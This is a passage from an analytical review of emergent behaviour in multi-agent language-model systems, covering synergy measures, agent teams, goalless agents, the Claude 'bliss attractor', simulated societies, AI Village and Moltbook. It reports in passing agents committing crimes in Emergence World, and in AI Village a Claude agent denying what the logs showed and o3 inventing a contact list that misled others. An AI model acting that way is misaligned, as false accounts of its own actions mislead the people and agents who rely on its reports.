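The pairwise results changed considerably with three categories. After Riedl subtracted steady trends, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). After Riedl subtracted the behaviour of the halving programs instead, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure in the first to sparse data. That may be right, but the choice of baseline still determines which groups count as synergistic. All three conditions still passed the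 practical criterion with three categories.

The definition of redundancy also matters in practice. When Riedl switched to the definition that takes the smaller individual amount and used a different correction for small samples, the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy fell from 32% to 20%.

The theory also leaves researchers to choose what to treat as the whole. Riedl chose the group error because the agents are trying to reduce it, and checked the results with a different summary of the guesses. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers must choose the parts, the outcome, the time span and the redundancy measure, and recommend reporting at least one alternative for each. They also advise ruling out shared cues in the experiment as the source of any synergy, which is difficult in the guessing game because every agent receives the same feedback.

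### When the prompt asks for coordination

The agents' guesses became tied to the course of the group only when they were prompted to do something like coordinate. The theory-of-mind prompt instructed each agent to consider what roles the other agents might be playing and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". By the standard used here, behaviour that a prompt specifies is designed, and this prompt came close to specifying that the agents complement the group.

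However, the prompt did not assign roles. All ten agents received the same instruction, so they had only the feedback to guide them to different sides of the target. The mix of personalities in a group also had no measurable effect on its success. If the roles formed in response to the feedback, the division of roles was emergent, even though the general aim was designed.

The experiment cannot confirm that the agents' roles formed through their influence on one another. A personality might lead an agent to guess a little low in any group. Riedl could check this by giving an agent feedback recorded from another group. If the agent settled into the same role, its personality would be enough to explain the role. Giving the theory-of-mind instruction to agents without personalities would also help, as would asking agents to think about the others without telling them to complement the group.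 GPT-4.1's training data may also have included accounts of human players falling into roles in this game, which is the leakage problem from the previous section.

Asking agents to take on different roles does not reliably help. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had language models play the same kind of game in groups of 2 to 17 and compared them with people. In one experiment with groups of two or three, the prompt advised each agent to develop a consistent role different from the others' and gave the group's previous total. Agents with this prompt needed more rounds than agents without it in five of six comparisons.

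The comparison with people suggests that the agents changed their guesses too much. In some games, players were told exactly how far off the sum was. When it was 20 too high, people typically lowered their combined guesses by about 15 and the models by about 28, so the models tended to overshoot. In groups of ten or more, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate, but none of the models' agents ever did this.

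Maini and colleagues then trained a smaller model to repeat its guesses. It almost never repeated them before training and nearly always did by the end. Groups often solved the most games with versions from partway through training, since a group whose members all repeat their guesses cannot correct its error. Mixing different models in one group made the agents more varied but did not improve results. As with the small Llama model, the agents differed but did not compensate for one another.

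### Comparing a team with independent agents

Instead of measuring synergy, researchers can stop the agents from interacting and measure how much worse the group performs. A fair comparison keeps the number of agents, the time and the computing budget the same, because several attempts usually beat one. If a team is compared only with a single agent, the benefit of extra attempts could be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that, under fixed budgets, repeated independent attempts consistently beat the agent-based approaches it tested.

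Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, made the fairer comparison, between teams that shared a forum and independent agents that had the same time but no forum. They used 12 long tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof. Each team had ten Qwen3.8-27B agents and ran for 12 hours without a manager or assigned roles, with each agent working on its own copy of the task. An automatic scorer graded every solution, and the team's score was that of its best solution.

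The average team beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. On a task that involved classifying network nodes, a single agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten independent agents 69.1, and a team 79.0. About 17 points of the team's 27-point lead over a single agent could have come from making ten attempts, and about 10 came from sharing.

The forum posts suggest how sharing helped. Agents mostly reported what they had tried and how it scored, and soon added short labels such as "WIN" and "FAIL". In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying can improve a team's result without any division of labour, so a team can beat independent agents without the synergy that Riedl looked for.

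Copying also has a drawback, because it draws agents towards the same solution. Wang and colleagues tested teams of 100 on four tasks, and on each one the best of ten separate teams of ten did better. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. They did only one to five runs for each of the larger team sizes, and the forum's index did not list every post in the largest teams.

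A team can also perform worse than its best member. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did so by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and did so more in larger teams.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Although all had the same prompt, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaws. The team found 266 flaws, and a separate group of agents working independently found 21. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets, which is a small share of the team's total but more than half of the independent agents' total. The team also processed about four times as much text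 and could search wherever it liked, while Anthropic assigned each independent agent a section of code. The small overlap therefore cannot show what the forum contributed.

The specialisation is more interesting, because all the agents started with the same instructions and nobody assigned specialities. But an agent that finds one kind of flaw early may keep looking for that kind, even if it never reads the forum. To find out how much the forum mattered, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same budget and freedom to choose where to search.

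## Agents left to run: talk about the self and simulated societies

Anthropic's bug-hunting agents chose their own specialities, but they all had the same job. Other researchers give agents a very loose task, or none at all, and watch what they do. The agents' behaviour then cannot simply be obedience to a goal, but it can still come from the model's training, the wording of the prompt, the available tools or the people who answer the agents' messages.

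### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. Each run had a single agent that could save notes and message a human operator. It worked in ten cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. Its prompt included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

Each agent spent its time in one of three ways. Some set themselves a project. For example, one o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants and wrote a program to test it. Others ran experiments on themselves, and the rest philosophised about their own nature.

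| Model | Runs spent on projects | Runs spent on self-experiments | Runs spent on philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes. It then made an easier prediction, that it would start the following cycle with some kind of reflection rather than a message.

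The differences between models are striking, but three runs is a small sample. A model that chose projects only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of choosing them in all three runs. Szeider also set the models' randomness very low, which tends to make repeated runs more alike. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) restarted a Claude agent many times on a clean computer with no goal and likewise found that its choices were not random.

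The set-up also encouraged some of the self-reflection. In the prompt, Szeider told agents "You exist in cycles" and described their output as a private note to themselves. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then picked emergence as its first topic.

Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns. Each agent ran alone, so none of this was group behaviour. The results are useful mainly as a baseline, because they show how a model may behave before another agent has influenced it.

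### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the two instances quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

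Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named the final stage the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave it specific tasks or roles.

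The bliss at the end of these conversations depended partly on the experimenters keeping them going. When Anthropic let the instances stop whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually finished before any spiritual material appeared.

Anthropic repeated the test on several generations of Claude for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. However, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on its uncertainty about its own experiences, which Anthropic counted as a separate topic.

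The endings changed more clearly. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards reached it. Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji (57%). In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to finish.

### Why the conversations drift

In the opening messages that Anthropic published, Opus 4 asks the other instance about its experience before that instance has written anything, so feedback between the two cannot explain how the topic first comes up. The model's trained character is a better explanation, especially because different generations of Claude favoured different topics in the same test.

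The evidence is more direct for Mythos Preview. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a part of the system card in which Anthropic estimated which training examples had most influenced the model's professions of uncertainty. Anthropic often found material about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Opus 4 to reach the bliss state, but training a model to be warm and curious could have had that effect.

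Feedback is a good explanation for the escalation that follows. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to an image generator repeatedly copying its own last picture, so that a slight bias in each copy accumulates. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that, whatever the subject, the instances reach a natural stopping point and start to express gratitude for the discussion, which builds into bliss. Two copies have the same tendencies, so neither is likely to change the subject. Anthropic could test this by pairing Claude with another company's model, or with a script that always gives a flat reply.

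The models probably picked up much of the vocabulary by imitating human writing, since people have written a great deal about consciousness, Buddhism and machines that become sentient. But all the leading models were trained on such texts, and GPT-5 and o3 never turned to philosophy in Szeider's experiment, so imitation alone does not explain why only some models do this.

The remaining possibility is introspection, in which the models' statements reflect their own internal states. Szeider's study gives a reason to doubt this. After the tenth cycle, he asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). He then put a different model in charge of the same agent and repeated the question, so the new model inherited the first model's history as if it were its own. Grok 4's rating was 1 after its own runs but averaged 9.3 after it inherited Claude Sonnet 4's.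 Grok's network was the same in both cases, so the inherited text must have determined much of its answer.

Models may still be able to introspect in some cases. Szeider cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. The researchers could check those predictions against what the models did, but nobody has a comparable way to check a statement about cosmic unity.

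The choice of topic was not emergent by the standard used here, because the model brought it to the conversation. The bliss state is a better candidate because it was unprompted and developed through the exchange. Szeider's account of three Opus 4.1 agents working alone describes a lot of philosophy but no bliss state at the end, although those runs were short and a human operator sometimes challenged the agents' ideas.

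### Early simulated societies

The best-known simulated society of language-model agents is Smallville, a virtual town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google described in *Generative Agents* (2023). Each of its 25 agents began with a short biography. The software around the model recorded what each agent observed, retrieved the memories that seemed most relevant, and prompted the agent to draw general conclusions and plan its day.

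The researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, she and other agents spread the news, and five of the twelve agents invited turned up at the right time. The researchers designed the party but not the way the news spread, since they told only Isabella about it.

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the memory and planning software, and people judged the agents' interview answers to be less believable. This tested individual agents rather than the society. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* that the findings about how information and relationships spread came from a single run.

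Smallville's residents had different personalities from the start. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, University of Tokyo, 2024) examines whether identical agents would become different. The researchers placed ten agents running on the small Llama 2 model on an empty 50-by-50 grid. The agents started with no memories or personalities, and their prompts differed only in name and position. In each of 100 steps, they sent messages to any agents within five squares, updated a summary of what had happened and moved.

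The agents soon began to describe things that were not there. In step 10, one of them suggested looking for a hidden treasure. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents hunting for the treasure, with a voting system and rotating leadership. Hashtags also spread. One agent used "#cooperation" in the first step, and its neighbours kept using it until step 34.

To measure individuality, the researchers gave the agents the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine of the ten agents had the same type and the tenth had another. At the end, the agents had five types, none of which were the original two. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the initial scores on three of the four scales were close to the middle, where a few different answers can change the type.

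Takata and colleagues also ran the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including zero, where no agent could hear another. At a range of zero, hashtags disappeared quickly, so their survival depended on interaction, and the agents developed fewer personality types. But the most common final type was the same at every range, which suggests that agents changed in a similar direction even when they were alone. The shared treasure hunt is therefore better evidence of emergence than the personality types, though the agents' tendency to turn an empty field into an adventure probably came from the model's training.

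### Emergence World

In spring 2026, the company Emergence AI ran a much more elaborate simulation. Its *Emergence World* describes five parallel worlds with ten agents each. Four worlds each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed models. The worlds otherwise had the same starting conditions and were meant to run for about 15 days.

The designers specified much about the agents and their worlds. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and matching goals. According to the project's description on GitHub, Emergence AI also gave each agent a personality, and gave the worlds a digital currency and a constitution that agents could amend. Proposals passed with 70% of the vote. Agents lost energy over time and had to earn more to survive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the more than 120 tools included ones for punching,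 intimidating and setting fires.

| World | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising when the run ended |
| Mixed models | 352 | Crime levelled off when seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | World ended after about four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents dead within seven days |

Angelo (2026) reported the results in *Fortune*, in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, under a headline that called Claude the safest. The crime totals don't reliably rank the models because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's and Gemini's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed almost none, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive.

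Claude's world was orderly but had little debate. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and Emergence AI suspects that the agents were approving whatever came up. In the mixed world, however, some of the agents running on Claude committed crimes, which Emergence AI interprets as a sign that they picked up bad habits from their neighbours.

The most widely discussed agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote was unusual but not a new kind of action, since the designers had provided the votes and the diary, and fiction offers many examples of dignified exits. The diary entry also does not show that Mira voted for the reason it gave.

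Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation does not fit Grok's world, which collapsed within days. Scarce energy and ready-made criminal tools could produce crime much sooner.

### What one run per model can show

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and says each world's overall behaviour was consistent. It does not give the number of runs, and all its published figures come from one run per world that it considered representative. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Gemini's agents usually commit about 700 crimes or whether the count varies widely between runs, say from 50 to 2,000.

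Chance alone can make single runs look very different. Suppose the choice of model made no difference and every world had a 50% chance of collapsing. If researchers ran one world with each of four models, there would be a 7 in 8 chance that some worlds would survive and others collapse, and the researchers might wrongly credit the survivors' models. If they instead ran two of the models five times each, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first model's worlds would all survive and the second's would all collapse.

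The ten agents in each world affect one another, so their actions are not independent observations of how the model behaves. A single early theft may lead to retaliation and then to a crime wave, in which hundreds of crimes stem from one event. To estimate the effect of the model, researchers have to treat each world as one observation.

Repeated runs could show that a model reliably produces an outcome in this setting, but not which part of the setting is responsible. To identify that part, researchers need ablations, in which they remove or replace one component and run the world again. They could stop energy from running down, take away the arson tool or give every agent the same personality. To find out why Claude's agents committed crimes in the mixed world, they could put them in an equally poor world with law-abiding neighbours. If the agents still stole, scarcity could explain the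 thefts without the influence of criminal neighbours. Emergence AI says that its results are not causal claims and that it plans more controlled experiments.

### The same world, ten times

Alisch and colleagues, most of them at the company Prior Computers, carried out this kind of repetition in November 2026. They gave 50 agents different personas and let them communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents, which ran on a Qwen3.5 model, had no goal and could ignore one another. The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, for a total of about 700 hours.

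In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. The researchers counted a pair as lasting if it stayed in touch for at least seven hours in a row. Of 37 measurements of the worlds, 32 were stable across the runs.

Some of the same pairs also formed in several worlds. This could happen by chance, especially among agents that have many partners in every world. The researchers therefore compared the results with shuffled networks in which each agent kept the same number of lasting partners. Pairs that formed in at least four worlds were 1.9 times as common as in the shuffled networks, and pairs that formed in at least five were 2.7 times as common.

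The researchers could not detect the effect with only five worlds, and it did not appear in ten worlds running on Llama 4 Scout. The result, though carefully repeated, may therefore apply only to one model and one set of personas.

Repeating a simulation can also show how much of a result was built in. The agents began every world with the same personas and no memories, so pairs that keep forming must be partly due to those personas. Nobody chose the pairs, and similar personalities did not make a lasting pair noticeably more likely. The tone of the first two hours of contact was a better predictor. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits in that time were 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely as average to last. However, this predicted lasting pairs no better than how much two agents talked once they were in contact.

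The researchers also swapped parts of agents to separate the effects of persona and experience. They gave 20 agents either the persona or the memories of a strongly authoritarian agent, then had them answer personality questionnaires. Either change moved an agent's answers about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, and memories had slightly more effect than the persona. In a running simulation, an agent that received another's memories and conversation history behaved like that agent from its next turn on. All 20 tests used the same authoritarian agent, so other personas might be easier or harder for memories to override.

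### AI Village

The agents in AI Village work on the real internet. AI Digest, a research group that follows AI capabilities, gives each agent its own computer and online accounts, and all the agents share a chat. Between April and December 2025, it ran 19 models on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village has since grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day.

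The agents can continue for months because the scaffold keeps a memory file for each one. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its file, and it shortens the file when the text grows too long. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". That is a fair description, but the agent could have worked it out by reading its instructions and its own file, without any special insight into itself.

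Agents also leave notes online for their future selves, including advice, essays and poems. Kozobarich found that the agents seldom return to these notes and often relearn the same lessons. The notes are a practical form of self-reference, but most have little effect on what the agents do later.

An agent's account of its own past can be wrong even when a record exists. In one game, the agents secretly rolled dice to decide who would be a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the shared chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. By the end of the day, the group had begun to doubt the logs.

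AI Digest gave the agents common goals and a chat for pursuing them, so their cooperation is not surprising. A contest to complete as many computer games as possible shows more about what interaction added. Agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stayed with whichever game they had started. The chat could also do harm. OpenAI's o3 once claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and the other agents believed it and wasted more than eight hours.

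Working together did not clearly make the agents more effective overall. In a few trials, a single agent working on one of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. AI Village's review of the year calls its results existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. It also warns that each model has only one instance with one history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept misclicking, recorded the failures as software bugs and came to expect more bugs. A new instance might never have developed that belief.

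The agents also had some free time between goals. During a break in 2025, they wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction story together, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. Before a later break, AI Digest told the agents they could do whatever they liked, but also suggested preparing for future goals or reflecting on the contest they had just finished. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in which agents with no assigned goal made generative art, news digests and bots. These agents had computers and months of projects behind them, which may be why they mostly built things instead of discussing consciousness.

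People contributed to some of the Village's early successes. In spring 2025, when visitors could still write in the chat, the agents raised $1,984 for charity. The organisers later repeated the goal with newer models and a chat closed to humans. The new agents produced several websites and a promotional video but raised less money. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop partly to the loss of human prompting and help, and partly to the lost novelty of an AI fundraiser. The organisers could at least read what visitors had written to the agents, whereas on Moltbook outside researchers cannot see the owners' instructions.

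## Moltbook: separating agents' behaviour from their owners'

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment, vote and set up communities while people watch. It opened on January 28, 2026, and Li reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents' posts about their own consciousness soon went viral, as did a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humanity and talk of a private language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta bought the site in March.

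Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that wakes an agent on a schedule called the heartbeat. Each time, it loads text files that the owner can edit, including one that describes the agent's character (SOUL.md) and one that stores its memories. An owner could therefore influence a post by giving the agent a philosophical character, by telling it to post something immediately, or by writing the post and publishing it under the agent's name. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

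### Timing as a sign of human prompting

Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and looked for uneven timing, which suggests that an owner prompted the agent. To measure unevenness, Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Here are two agents that each post five times in 16 hours:

| Gaps between posts | Average gap | Standard deviation | Ratio |
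|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours | 4 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.18 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours | 4 hours | 5.2 hours | 1.30 |

Li treats a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. The top agent would count as autonomous, while the bottom one looks as if its owner prompted it for an evening and then stopped.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining authors, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

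Li then searched for the earliest post or comment on each of six viral themes and compared how common the themes were before and after the site's temporary shutdown in early February.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
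| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Private language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, which Li considers strong evidence that people staged the viral material. But Li could classify only four of the agents that first posted these themes. Four agents picked at random from all those Li could classify would include no autonomous agent about 51% of the time, so this result could easily be due to chance.

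The verdicts also depend on a generous rule, under which Li called a theme human-seeded if its first author had irregular timing or if its share fell by more than half. The manifestos met only the second condition, although fads often fade on their own. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than talk of consciousness, but Li attributed the fall in "my human" to the site, whose instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

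### Other causes of irregular timing

In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) agrees that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting is poor evidence of a human author. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, retry after hitting a usage limit, or stop because its owner closed a laptop. It may also check the site and decide not to post.

On February 5, during Li's study, the site cut its recommended interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, according to archived copies of its instructions examined in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 40 hours, then every half hour for another 40, would have a ratio of 1.24, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

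Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of the 100 most active agents that were still running in March. All but one acted at irregular intervals, yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they are not a direct test of Li's classification, but they show that fully automated activity can be very irregular.

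One such agent may have started the consciousness theme. Li describes the first post on it as a discussion of "error correction" in several fields and thinks a person probably wrote it, partly because it was so sophisticated, but language models can easily write such posts. Li is probably referring to a post by an agent called Dominus, which appears in Lewis's data with a very similar title. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. No person could have typed it in that time, though the owner could still have told the agent what to write about.

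Regular timing doesn't rule out an owner's influence either. *When Agents Talk*, a 2026 analysis of the site, notes that owners can specify an agent's beliefs, tone and topics in a file. Wilson and colleagues tested how much such files matter by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, all on a fixed schedule. Agents that differed only in their character file averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment. An agent told to be argumentative used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as one with the default file. Each character had only one agent, and the prompt included a reminder to follow the file, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the files clearly affected what the agents wrote, even though no one prompted them outside the schedule.

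Li compared the timing of posts with two other signs of human influence, promotional language and the kind of X account that owned the agent. Neither was related to how regularly an agent posted. Li interprets this to mean that the signals reflect different kinds of influence. That is possible, but without a relationship to timing, neither of the other signs supports the classification.

Timing is more convincing evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the early part of Li's data, almost all of them on February 5. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the site had no bot farms, because 99.99% of the linked X accounts controlled a single agent, but one person can open many X accounts.

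### The shutdown as a test

Since the other signals did not help, Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. After the security breach, the site went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login token. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents came back first.

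But every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so the order of return shows which owners were paying attention, and an attentive owner may reconnect an agent and then leave it alone. The share of agents with regular timing rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6. Li attributes this to agents on a heartbeat, which supposedly needed no manual reconnection and resumed before the human operators did. This contradicts Li's other explanation, and it cannot be right if the site cancelled every token.

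The shutdown may also have made regular agents look irregular. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours has a ratio of 1.44. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, it alone would cause many agents that posted both before and after the shutdown to count as human-influenced.

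Even the dates of the outage are unclear. Li gives its start as both January 31 and February 1, but only February 1 fits a length of 44 hours. Li's data also include 101 comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline.

Li acknowledges that the study had no posts of known origin and suggests testing the method on agents whose prompts researchers control. Until someone does that, 54.8% is only the share of agents that posted irregularly, and it is unknown how many of them had a person behind their posts.

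### What changed when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues avoid the problem of judging individual owners by studying instructions that the site gave to all agents. At each visit, an agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. The researchers compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, found six changes, and measured the agents' behaviour before and after each. A limit on comments in January had no visible effect. The other five changes were followed by larger shifts:

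| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment: 90.1%, then 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Actions on an agent's first day: 32.9, then 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055, then 4,167 |
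| February 25 | A puzzle to verify each post, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day: 12,176, then 31,629 |
| About March 1 | A new checklist that told agents not to post just because time had passed | Posts per day: 33,868, then 17,616 |

The researchers classify behaviour that shifted with the instructions as instruction-driven. This includes the volume of posts, comments and spam. They classify behaviour that persisted through all six changes as model-driven, meaning it comes from the language model. Their examples include an agreeable tone, similar vocabulary in every community and similar profiles, 62% of which described the agent in terms of AI or technology.

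The distinction is useful, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Each change reached all agents at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Cryptocurrency posts fell after the new rule, as they would if agents were obeying it, but their share of posts in the "general" community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that other posts there also fell by about 79%, so something besides the rule must have reduced posting. The March checklist halved the number of posts, but there were still more than before the changes of February 25. The limits on new agents are the clearest case, but because they restrict what agents can do, they are little evidence of what agents would choose.

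Persistence also does not show that a behaviour comes from the model, because the owners' files and OpenClaw's default files may have stayed the same throughout and could produce the same stable habits. For example, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues list this among the model-driven behaviours, but they also attribute it to a checklist that did not tell agents to look for replies until March.

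In a more direct test, Wilson and colleagues gave five models the same instructions. Average length ranged from 92 to 216 words, and the rate of disagreement from 11% to 20%. The model therefore seems to matter, though it affected length less than the character file did. Again, they tested only one agent per model.

Default files and trained habits could also explain much of the agents' talk about consciousness, even if their owners didn't ask for it. OpenClaw's template for the character file includes the line "You're becoming someone." Claude models tend to discuss consciousness when left to talk among themselves, and Claude accounted for 89% of the few Moltbook agents whose profiles named a model. If these were the causes, the theme was not human-staged in Li's sense, but it was not emergent either, because the agents were already inclined towards it when they joined the site.

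### Norms, rewards and drifting personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for social behaviour in a month of activity by 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and asked a language model whether the most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable norm. In 68.8% of the communities, at least one group did. Agents could have learned these patterns from one another, but they could also have received the same template. More than half of the posts in the data were machine-readable commands for creating a token called mbc-20, which look alike because the token's format requires it.

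The reaction to those commands is better evidence of social behaviour. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the token in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One said, "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the commands' data format. These agents were responding to what others had done, and no study reports an instruction to complain about the token. But a model could also have learned to dislike spam in training, and Feng and colleagues do not show that the complaints reduced the spam.

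Their evidence on rewards is weaker. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. Among the most popular agents the share was about 60%, which they interpret as a response to the reward. But an agent that posts once a day for ten days would also have a share of 60% if its fourth post were the most popular, even though its posting rate never changed. Early posts are also more likely to be the most popular because they have had longer to collect votes. It would be better to compare agents with similar histories, where some received many votes by chance.

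Feng and colleagues also report that agents drifted away from their personas after their most popular post. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between an agent's posts and its profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, with declines for 71% of agents. However, the researchers found that similarity declined during agents' first week whether or not they had received many votes. An agent may simply introduce itself first and then move on to other subjects.

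The profiles were a poor guide to behaviour from the start. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's profile closely enough to pass a threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and profiles would pass. Agents may still have followed their owners' instructions, because the researchers used only the short public profile, and the detailed instructions are in the character file, which outsiders cannot see. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers wrote the character files, the agents followed them closely.

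### Whether the agents were socialising

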